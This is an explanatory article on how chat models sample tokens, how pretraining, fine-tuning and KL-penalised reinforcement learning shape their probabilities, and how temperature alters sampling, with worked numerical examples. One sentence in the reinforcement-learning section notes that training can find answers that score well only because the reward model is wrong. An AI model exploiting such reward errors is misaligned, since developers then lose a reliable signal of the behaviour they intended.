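# Next-token prediction in chat models: training objective, sampling temperature and planning ahead

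## How a chat model writes one token at a time

A chat model is a computer program that answers written messages. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on chat models. The program uses a language model, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. Predicting here means assigning a probability to every possible next word. To write a reply, the program repeatedly picks one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Engineers call such a model autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input.

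Understanding this loop helps people who run a chat model decide how freely it should pick among the probable words, which they control mostly through a setting called temperature. It also helps anyone who reads that a model "planned" a sentence work out where in the loop a plan could be.

### From text to logits

Before the model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are about a word long and often include the space before the word. Other languages need more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein, including three for "Trägheit" (inertia).

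The vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens a model can read or write. Lists of about 32,000 entries were once typical, and *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) shows how far current models exceed that. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Some entries are markers that show where a message starts and stops, and whether the user or the assistant wrote it. The model therefore receives a whole chat, with the operator's standing instructions, the user's questions and the model's earlier replies, as one row of tokens called the context. In gpt-oss-120b, the context can be up to 131,072 tokens long.

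Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. In gpt-oss-120b the list is 2,880 numbers long. The vector passes through a stack of 36 layers, and each layer adds something to it. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states form a grid, with a column for every token in the context and a row for every layer.

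Every layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The second processes information within each position, as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes it. For attention, the model computes three shorter vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the current position's query matches the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to add up the values.

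Take the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At the word "it", in an example that Jurafsky and Martin use, attention puts heavy weight on both "chicken" and "road", since the sentence might go on "was too tired" or "was too wide". The hidden state at "it" ends up with something from each. Traffic runs in one direction only. A mask sets the weight on every later position to zero, so nothing ever flows from right to left. (Half the layers of gpt-oss-120b are narrower still and reach back just 128 tokens.)

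To choose the next token, the program needs only the hidden state at the last position after the last layer. The model takes the dot product of this vector and a stored vector for each entry in the vocabulary. Each result is a logit, the raw score of one candidate token. For gpt-oss-120b, this produces 201,088 logits and takes about 579 million multiplications. The model repeats this work at every step, even though most of the candidates are implausible.

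### From logits to a drawn token

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the context is "The soup was too" and the vocabulary holds only four tokens, with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Candidate | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability | Range for the draw |
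|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 | 0 to 0.644 |
| salty | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 | 0.644 to 0.881 |
| cold | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 | 0.881 to 0.968 |
| thin | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 | 0.968 to 1 |

The third column adds up to 11.475, and 7.389 divided by 11.475 is 0.644. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, as Kadav and colleagues stress. Adding 10 to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the division. A candidate whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.72 times as probable. These figures are for temperature 1, which leaves the gaps as they are, while any other temperature stretches or shrinks them.

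The program then draws a token by generating a random number between 0 and 1 and finding which token's range it falls in, as *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) explains. If the number is 0.71, the token is "salty". All the randomness comes from outside the network, so the same random numbers applied to the same probabilities would give the same text. (Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, here "hot".) The program appends "salty" to the context, the model computes new logits for the token after "The soup was too salty", and the process repeats until the draw produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

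Readers therefore cannot reliably infer the model's probabilities from one output. Someone who sees "salty" in this sentence about soup cannot tell that "hot" was much more probable.

### The probability of a whole answer

The probability of an entire answer follows from the chain rule. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) writes this, for an answer of T tokens, as

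$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where a chat model also takes the user's message into account at every step. After "So long and thanks for", in an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the token "all" has probability 0.44, and once "all" is in place "the" has 0.77. The two in that order have 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Products of this kind shrink fast. An answer of 200 tokens, each with the comfortable probability of 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion, and programs usually add up logarithms to avoid handling such tiny numbers.

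The chain rule is an identity that holds for any probability distribution over texts, including the texts of a novelist who chose the last line first. A product of single steps can therefore describe a writer who looks past the next word. *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* (2026) counts it as the main advantage of the left-to-right method that a series of local decisions can represent dependencies across long stretches of text.

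The probability that a reply's first token is "Unfortunately" equals the summed probability of all the complete replies that begin with it, most of them refusals or bad news. A model that estimates this probability correctly has somehow accounted for how such replies continue. It might do so by representing particular later words, or through a loose association between a type of question and a type of opening, and the formula doesn't determine which.

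### What carries over to the next step

The standard loop has no step that deletes a token once it has been drawn. If the model gets the first digit of a sum wrong, that digit stays in the context, and the model can only correct it by adding more text ("no, that should be 42"). The context also doesn't include the candidates that weren't drawn or their probabilities, so after the program draws "salty", the text has no record that "hot" had a probability of 0.644.

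Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, tested giving the next step a blend of the drawn token and the discarded probabilities. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points across four models and four tests. The gain is small, and some of it may come from an extra setting that could be tuned for the new method on two of the tests. When they instead fed back an average of all candidates, weighted by probability, most results got worse, in one case by 22.9 points. The discarded probabilities therefore seem to contain useful information, though existing models work best with one definite token as input.

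Information flows only from left to right, so adding a token doesn't change the hidden states of earlier tokens. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes this property formally. Programs therefore cache the keys and values of all past positions at every layer and compute only those of the new token at each step, as *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, from decoding, in which it generates the reply token by token.

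For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 500, a program without a cache would have to process 624,750 positions, while one with a cache processes 1,499. A language model usually doesn't recompute earlier positions, and if it did, it would get the same hidden states, so it is misleading to say, as people sometimes do, that it starts from nothing at every word.

The cache can hold far more information about each token than the text can. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 201,088 carries at most 17.6 bits. For that same token, gpt-oss-120b computes up to 36,864 cached numbers (36 layers, each with eight keys and eight values of 64 numbers), or roughly 590,000 bits at 16 bits per number. These figures measure capacity rather than useful content.

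However, attention carries information only upward through the layers, as Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) explain in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*. If the model computes something in layer 30 at one position, later positions can use it from layer 31 onward, but their lower layers get it only if it shows in the drawn token. The last layer's output, which produces the logits, has no layer above it, so it can affect later positions only through that token. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions that take two steps of reasoning, where models sometimes completed the first step in too late a layer to finish the second. Routing the late result back into an earlier layer repaired up to 66% of these failures. A plan held in hidden states would also have to form in an early enough layer for later positions to use it.

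Generating one token at a time allows a model to hold information about later words before it writes them, but doesn't require it to. Hidden states do contain more than the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces an instrument that lists the words a hidden state tends to make the model write, now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the instrument listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. Those words concern progress through a task, however. The instrument also averages over a thousand other prompts, so it shows what a state usually leads to, not what is coming in the current reply. More direct evidence comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who found candidate rhyme words active inside a model before it had begun the line that would end in one of them.

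### Reasoning tokens and drafted tokens

Many chat models write out their reasoning before they answer. They sample the reasoning tokens one at a time, in the same loop that produces the answer. gpt-oss labels its reasoning "analysis" and its answer "final", and the software uses the labels to determine what to show. The standard procedure uses as much computation on an obvious word as on a hard one, according to Google's *Accelerating Gemma 4*, so a model does more computation before it answers by writing more tokens first. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at its low reasoning setting and 92.5% at its high one, both without tools.

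OpenAI advises developers to remove old reasoning when the conversation moves to another turn. Hidden states normally persist, but removing the reasoning changes the text before the earlier answer, so the model has to recompute the hidden states of that answer's tokens.

Some systems speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes how the program accepts drafted tokens from left to right until it rejects one, then discards that token and the rest of the draft. The acceptance rule preserves the large model's probabilities. For example, if the draft model gives "hot" a probability of 0.8 and the large model gives it 0.644, the program accepts a drafted "hot" 80.5% of the time, and 0.8 × 0.805 is 0.644. After a rejection, it draws a replacement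 from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the large model did. Each possible answer is therefore as likely as it would be if the large model wrote one token at a time. Google reports speeds up to three times higher for its Gemma 4 models.

In one version, the drafter uses the large model's hidden states. Cohen and Ramanovich (2026), in *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction*, attached a small network to the top of a finished Google phone model and trained only the addition. It gets nearly two extra tokens right per pass and drafts more accurately than a separate model of similar size that uses only the text. The hidden states evidently make the next few words easier to guess, but this is far from showing that the large model has planned them. The hidden states also summarize the text so far much better than a small network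 could on its own, and notification summaries, one of the tasks, are fairly predictable anyway.

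## What the model is trained to do

The probabilities used to write a reply come from training, in which a program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve a score. Developers first score the model on existing text, then on example answers, and finally on answers it writes itself. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes roughly this order, in pipelines that have become increasingly elaborate.

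### Pretraining and the cross-entropy loss

Pretraining uses a huge collection of existing text. At each position the model computes probabilities for the next token from the tokens before it, and the program looks up the token that actually follows. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave this token. The average penalty over N tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

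$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, 1.39 if it gave 0.25, and 4.61 if it gave 0.01. Each halving of the probability adds 0.69. A model that spread its probability evenly over gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary would have a loss of 12.2 on every token. By the chain rule, the token losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so a lower loss means that the model assigns the training text a higher probability.

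In the earlier example, the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.644 and "salty" 0.237. If the text reads "The soup was too salty", the loss at "salty" is 1.44. The program calculates how each parameter affects the loss and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For the logits, this direction is easy to calculate. The true token's logit gets an upward push of 1 minus its probability, here 0.763, and every other logit gets a downward push equal to its own probability, which is 0.644 for "hot".

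If 70% of the texts with this context continue with "hot", and the model gives "hot" a probability of q, those texts push its logit up by 0.7 × (1 − q) on average, and the rest push it down by 0.3 × q. The pushes cancel when q is 0.7. If we treat all the other words as one alternative, the average loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7, compared with 0.765 at q = 0.9 and 0.693 at q = 0.5.

The same holds for any number of candidates. If the true distribution is p and the model's is q, the average loss splits into two parts:

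$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i \;=\; -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \;+\; \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first part on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, and the model can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the true conditional distribution, and that minimum is above zero wherever the text could have gone on in more than one way. ("True" here means true of the text collection. If most people write something false, the loss is lowest for a model that gives the falsehood its full share.)

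### Teacher forcing

During pretraining, the model always predicts the next token from the true preceding text, a practice engineers call teacher forcing. After "The soup was too salty", for example, it predicts the next token from those five words, even though it would have sampled "hot" more often than "salty".

In teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the real tokens before it rather than from its own earlier predictions. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that this follows directly from the loss. The chain rule splits the probability of a text into factors, and each factor depends on the tokens that really came before. Teacher forcing is also fast. The whole text is available in advance and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a single pass over 1,000 tokens gives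 999 predictions to score.

A model trained only on other people's text gets no practice in continuing its own. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that such a model never learns to handle errors that compound during generation. For example, after writing a wrong digit in a sum, it has to continue a kind of text that may be rare in its training data.

### Why the right probability of "an" depends on the noun

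Suppose a text so far reads "She works as", and an article and a noun come next. The noun is "accountant" with probability 0.3, "engineer" with 0.2 and "nurse" with 0.5. "Accountant" and "engineer" need "an", so the correct probability of "an" is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. After "an", the probability of "accountant" is 0.6 and that of "engineer" is 0.4. By the chain rule, the probability of "an accountant" is again 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

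A model that gives "an" a probability of 0.15, based on how common the two articles are in general, has an average loss of 1.03 at this position, compared with 0.69 for the correct probability. The correct probability also depends on the context. If an earlier sentence mentions a hospital ward and the probability of "nurse" rises to 0.9, the correct probability of "an" drops to 0.1. A perfect next-token predictor must therefore take later words into account, at least in the sense that its probability for this token must change when the probabilities of later words change.

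Blondel and colleagues prove the general version for whole answers. They show that the ideal logit is a score for the token itself plus a term that sums up the value of everything that could follow.

Nobody could calculate that second term by brute force, because gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary allows about 10^53 continuations of only ten tokens. A real network has to approximate the sum from the text to its left. The proof assumes that the model can represent any function and that training reaches the minimum of the loss, and the supporting experiments use language models small enough to calculate the sum exactly. The proof shows what the loss rewards, but not how close a large network gets to that minimum.

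### Example answers

Pretraining produces a base model. Given only a question, it may well continue with another question, since lists of questions are a common kind of text.

Many developers now add a stage that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls mid-training. To prepare the model for reinforcement learning, they train it on selected text with extra mathematics, science and code, typically 100 to 500 billion tokens in total. The guide cites the OctoThinker experiment, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved reasoning in Qwen models but failed on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to behaviors such as self-correction, which Qwen had already learned from text dense in reasoning.

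Developers next fine-tune the model on example answers. According to *The Mathematics of Teaching Machines to Think*, they collect between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand good responses to instructions and train on them with the same next-token loss as before. If 60% of the example answers to some kind of request open with "Sure", the loss is lowest when the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6. At this stage the model still predicts text, but now it predicts how the people who wrote the examples would answer.

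Whether an answer is right has little effect on this loss. In a 200-token solution where one digit determines the answer, a model that assigns every correct token a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.105. If it assigns that digit a probability of only 0.01, the average rises to just 0.128, but the model will nearly always get the problem wrong.

### Reinforcement learning scores whole answers

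In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete answers to a prompt, a program gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) describes pretraining and reinforcement learning as nearly identical loops. Both raise the probability of particular tokens after particular contexts, but pretraining favors tokens that came next in an existing text, while reinforcement learning favors tokens in high-reward answers.

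The reward may come from people's preferences or from a check. For preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called the reward model learns to score them. In the usual formula, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set out, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

so a score that is higher by 1 means a 73% chance of being preferred. Preferences are noisy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two projects in which annotators agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

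Checks suit tasks with a definite answer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* gives examples in which the reward is 1 if the model answers 77 when asked for the sum of all primes below 20, or if its program for Fibonacci numbers returns 55 for the tenth. The lecture compares pretraining to most of a cake, fine-tuning to the icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry. It adds that for agents, which are models that act through tools, reinforcement learning may now use too much computing for the cherry comparison to fit.

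In reinforcement learning, the model usually gets one score for the whole answer. Some methods, such as GRPO, have the model write several answers to the same prompt and compare their scores. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers are then 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training pushes up the probability of every token in a right answer, including tokens that contributed nothing to getting it right.

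Current pipelines combine these methods with others. A survey of post-training by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also lists distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, and rewards for single steps of reasoning. Readers therefore learn little about a model from the phrase "trained by reinforcement learning" unless they also know what earned the reward.

### The best distribution when leaving the reference model costs something

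If reward were the only objective, the best possible model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, as Korbak and colleagues point out, even when many other answers are nearly as good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training with a learned reward model can also find answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that came out of fine-tuning. Write π for the new model's distribution over complete answers to a prompt and π_ref for the reference model's. Training then tries to maximise

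$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r(y) is the reward of answer y and β sets the price of moving away. The best distribution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the optimum, write out the KL divergence and move the reward inside its logarithm. The objective becomes

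$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is fixed, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when π equals π*. Training with this penalty therefore means matching a distribution, much as pretraining does. But no text collection follows this distribution, and the KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction.

If the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers with rewards 1 and 0, the answer with reward 1 ends up e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other at β = 0.5, but only about 1.6 times as probable at β = 2.

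Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also uses this formula, but without reinforcement learning. It solves the formula for the reward, which is β times the logarithm of π*(y)/π_ref(y), plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, DPO puts this expression into the preference formula and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers.

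### From whole answers to single tokens

A chat model still has to write the best distribution one token at a time. The probability of a next token under π* is the sum over all complete answers that continue the context with that token. Each of those answers contributes its reference probability times exp(r/β). The reference probability of the token itself is a common factor, and once we take it out, what remains is an average over continuations:

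$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid s, a\right]$$

Here s is the context, a is a candidate token, and the average is taken over continuations generated by the reference model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive this form in *Q♯* and apply it to rewards given only at the end of an answer.

Suppose a user asks for the product of two large numbers. The reference model starts 70% of its replies with "The" and states a result immediately, and 10% of these replies are right. It starts the other 30% with "First" and works through the steps, and 60% of these are right. The reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 7.389 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

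- "The": the average is 0.1 × 7.389 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.639, and 0.7 × 1.639 = 1.147.
- "First": the average is 0.6 × 7.389 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.833, and 0.3 × 4.833 = 1.450.

Dividing each product by their sum, 2.597, gives "The" a probability of about 0.44 and "First" about 0.56. The two words are equally good English and neither receives a reward by itself, but "First" gains probability because of what tends to follow it.

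The later tokens also shift, so the share of correct answers rises by more than the change in the opening alone would explain. The table shows the same calculation for other values of β.

| β | "The" | "First" | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | over 99.9% |

Even at β = 0.1, "The" still has a probability of 0.28, because 28% of the reference model's right answers begin with it (0.07 out of 0.25) and every right answer gets the same reward. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related mixture, of short and long written reasoning for the same task, and explains mathematically how reinforcement learning improves on next-token prediction there.

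This calculation averages the exponentials of the rewards, and it is easy to take the exponential of the average reward by mistake. With that mistake, "First" comes out at 0.54 when β = 0.5, which is a small error, but at 0.98 instead of 0.72 when β = 0.1. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier methods for steering by the plain average, which doesn't in general lead to the optimum.

The plain average is still a valid target for a single training step. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) studies training for agents that penalizes distance from whichever recent version of the model wrote the answers. One of the paper's step targets weights each token by its average reward, though Zhang notes that multiplying such token targets together generally doesn't give the optimum for whole answers.

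Updating the reference model between rounds also lets the trained model move further from its starting point. If each of two rounds reached its whole-answer optimum at β = 0.5, the factors exp(r/0.5) would multiply, giving the same result as one round at β = 0.25. To interpret a developer's KL penalty, a reader therefore needs to know which model it uses as the reference.

### What the reference model rarely writes

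*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an answer that starts at zero probability stays at zero, because the formula multiplies by the reference probability. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so in practice the outcome depends on whether the model writes the answer often enough during training for it to be rewarded.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to only 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples, before or after training.

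Models did better when the reward gave partial credit. Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% when the reward measured how close its text came to the quotation. On one competition mathematics problem, a model that was right in 3.9% of samples improved to 10.2% when only the final answer was rewarded, and to 92.2% when intermediate steps earned credit.

Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the base model, contrary to a popular view that it only makes existing abilities more reliable. Their mathematics result shows that training can succeed even when the starting probability is low. But they built the reward for that one problem, around five steps they already knew to be useful, and developers rarely know the necessary steps so exactly. The starting rate was also 3.9%, which is low but not negligible.

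### "Just next-token predictors"

People often describe chat models as next-token predictors, sometimes as "just" next-token predictors. The description is also common in technical writing. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model as "a machine that predicts the next token", and *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) calls next-token prediction the core idea of models like ChatGPT.

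There is a good case for describing a chat model as a next-token predictor. At every step, before and after reinforcement learning, the network takes in a context and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Murray Shanahan calls this "an engineering fact". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes Shanahan as its main opponent. Shanahan finds it remarkable that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems a model hasn't seen before, and doesn't use the description to belittle the models.

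The mathematics of the penalty gives some support to the view that the trained model still makes predictions. Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. In the multiplication example, a model trained with a very small β gives "The" a probability of 0.28. This is the correct probability that the reference model's answer begins with "The", given that the answer is correct, so one could call it a prediction.

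Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a thing's function can change when people redesign it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer started adding colours and moulds for children. Likewise, they argue, a model that developers have optimised to answer questions is a question answerer, whatever its first training was for. They also argue that the label "next-token predictor" leaves too much unexplained, including why a model trained on baseball knows about pitchers but not about whisking eggs. This argument is weaker, because a defender of the label can reply that what a model knows depends on which texts it learned to predict.

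McGoldrick uses two chess programs to explain the role of training. One was trained on grandmasters' games and picks the move a grandmaster would probably play. The other has explored every possible game and picks the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time, but it would be odd to call the second a next-move predictor, because no record of past play determines which move it should choose.

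Much of the disagreement over the term "next-token predictor" is about the word "predict". If it means assigning a probability to each possible next token, every model described here predicts. If it means estimating how existing text continues, the term fits the base model and the model fine-tuned on examples, but not the model trained with rewards. At β = 0.5, reward training raises the probability of "First" from 0.30 to 0.56. The new figure isn't the frequency of that word in any collection of text, and it is a worse forecast of what the example writers would do. The term accurately describes the form of the output but leaves out part of the training objective.

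Calling a chat model a "reward maximiser" isn't very informative either, because the label could apply even to a base model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the logits of any language model are optimal for some reward function. A user can't learn from either "reward maximiser" or "next-token predictor" which texts and rewards shaped a particular model.

The finished product's behavior depends on more than training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats "just next-token predictors" as a half-truth and points to software that runs a model in a loop with tools, carrying out the actions its predicted tokens specify and adding the results to its context. GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The paper recommends specifying the whole deployed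 system, including its tools and its rule for sampling tokens, as well as the pretraining objective.

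## How to calculate the effect of temperature

Training fixes the model's parameters, and with them the logits it computes for any given context. The operator can still change how those logits become probabilities. Temperature is a positive number T, and the program divides every logit by T before it applies the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The logits in the soup example are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Dividing them by T = 2 gives 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, whose exponentials are 2.718, 1.649, 1 and 0.607. The exponentials add up to 5.974, so the probability of "hot" is 2.718 / 5.974 = 0.455.

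| Candidate | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.455 | 0.289 |
| salty | 1 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.276 | 0.261 |
| cold | 0 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.167 | 0.236 |
| thin | −1 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.214 |

One can also calculate the effect of temperature without the logits, by raising each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and dividing each result by their sum. This works because e^(z/T) = (e^z)^(1/T). Before the division, this means squaring each probability when T = 0.5 and taking its square root when T = 2.

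Probabilities from a real model follow the same rule. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) lists a model's candidates for the end of a sentence that explains a rainbow by the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At T = 1, the model gives "light" 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, a ratio of about 76. At T = 3, the ratio should be the cube root of 76, or about 4.2, which matches the listed probabilities of 34.4% and 8.1%.

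### The limits, and greedy decoding

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature never changes their order, so "hot" stays more probable than "salty" at every temperature, and only how much more probable changes. A candidate whose logit is 1 higher than another's is 7.4 times as probable at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2.

As T approaches 0, the top token's lead over the others grows without limit. "Hot" already has a probability of 0.99995 at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs use greedy decoding instead. As T grows towards infinity, every scaled logit approaches 0 and all tokens approach the same probability, which is 0.25 in this example and 1 in 201,088 for gpt-oss-120b.

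Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, can trap a model in a loop. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2, a base model from that year, with methods that seek the most probable text, including beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once and extends the most probable ones. Given an opening about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 wrote the name of a Mexican university again and again. For most phrases they tried, each repetition made another one more probable. Greedy decoding has no randomness to break such a loop.

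### Why entropy rises with temperature

Entropy, the measure of spread that set the floor for the training loss, applies to the model's own probabilities too:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For the four soup words, the entropy is 0.46 at T = 0.5, 0.95 at T = 1 and 1.25 at T = 2. The maximum for four candidates is ln 4, or 1.39. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture, since it gives the number of equally likely words that would be just as spread out, here 1.6, 2.6 and 3.5. To compare candidate lists of different lengths, *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the entropy by its maximum, which here gives 33%, 68% and 90%.

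A short derivation shows that entropy must rise. Write β for 1/T and Z for the sum of the exponentials. The logarithm of each probability is βz − ln Z, so

$$H = \ln Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[z]$$

where E[z] is the average logit, weighted by the current probabilities. When β changes, ln Z changes at the rate E[z], and E[z] itself changes at the rate Var(z), the variance of the logits under the same probabilities. The two E[z] terms cancel, which leaves dH/dβ = −β Var(z). Since β changes at the rate −1/T² as T changes,

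$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{T^3}$$

A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if all the logits are equal. In the soup example, the variance at T = 1 is 0.617, so raising T to 1.1 should add about 0.06 to the entropy, and it does.

Raising the temperature increases the probability of a token whose logit is below the probability-weighted average logit and decreases it for a token above that average. The average falls as T rises, because probability shifts towards tokens with lower logits. The probability of "salty" therefore rises until T is about 2.4, where it reaches 0.277, and then falls towards 0.25.

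### What temperature leaves alone

Temperature redistributes probability among candidates that the model has already scored. It doesn't change what the model knows, although people sometimes describe a high temperature as making a model more imaginative or a low one as making it more truthful. Suppose that at T = 1 a model assigns probability 0.6 to a wrong date and 0.4 to the right one, with no other candidates. The right date's probability falls to 0.31 at T = 0.5 and rises to 0.45 at T = 2, but no temperature raises it above 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent, so when the model's first choice is wrong, it gives that wrong answer more often.

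The program divides the logits by T only after the network has computed them, so temperature does not change the network's logits at the current step, although people often think it does. At the first token of a reply, the network's logits are the same whether T is 0.2 or 2.

Changing T can also change later logits, because the drawn token joins the context. With a random number of 0.71, the program draws "salty" at T = 1 but "hot" at T = 0.5, where the range for "hot" extends to 0.865. The model then continues a different sentence in each case. A request in the prompt to "answer at temperature 0" adds tokens to the context, which may change the logits, but it does not change the program's value of T.

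### Why flattening a large vocabulary can ruin text

T = 2 does little harm when the only candidates are four plausible soup words. But a real vocabulary contains a huge number of tokens that would make no sense in a given place, and flattening the distribution raises the probability of all of them.

Suppose one good token has a logit 20 higher than each of 100,000 bad tokens. The good token is about 485 million times as probable as any particular bad token at T = 1, and still 22,000 times as probable at T = 2. The combined probability of the bad tokens, relative to that of the good token, is 100,000 × e^(−20/T). At T = 1.5 this ratio is 0.162, so the chance of drawing a bad token is 0.162 divided by 1.162, or 14%. The chance of 200 draws in a row without a bad token is the good token's probability to the power 200.

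| T | Share of the bad tokens | Chance of 200 clean draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.000004% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 96% |
| 1.2 | 0.6% | 32% |
| 1.3 | 2% | 1.6% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 1 in 11 trillion |
| 2 | 82% | less than 1 in 10^148 |

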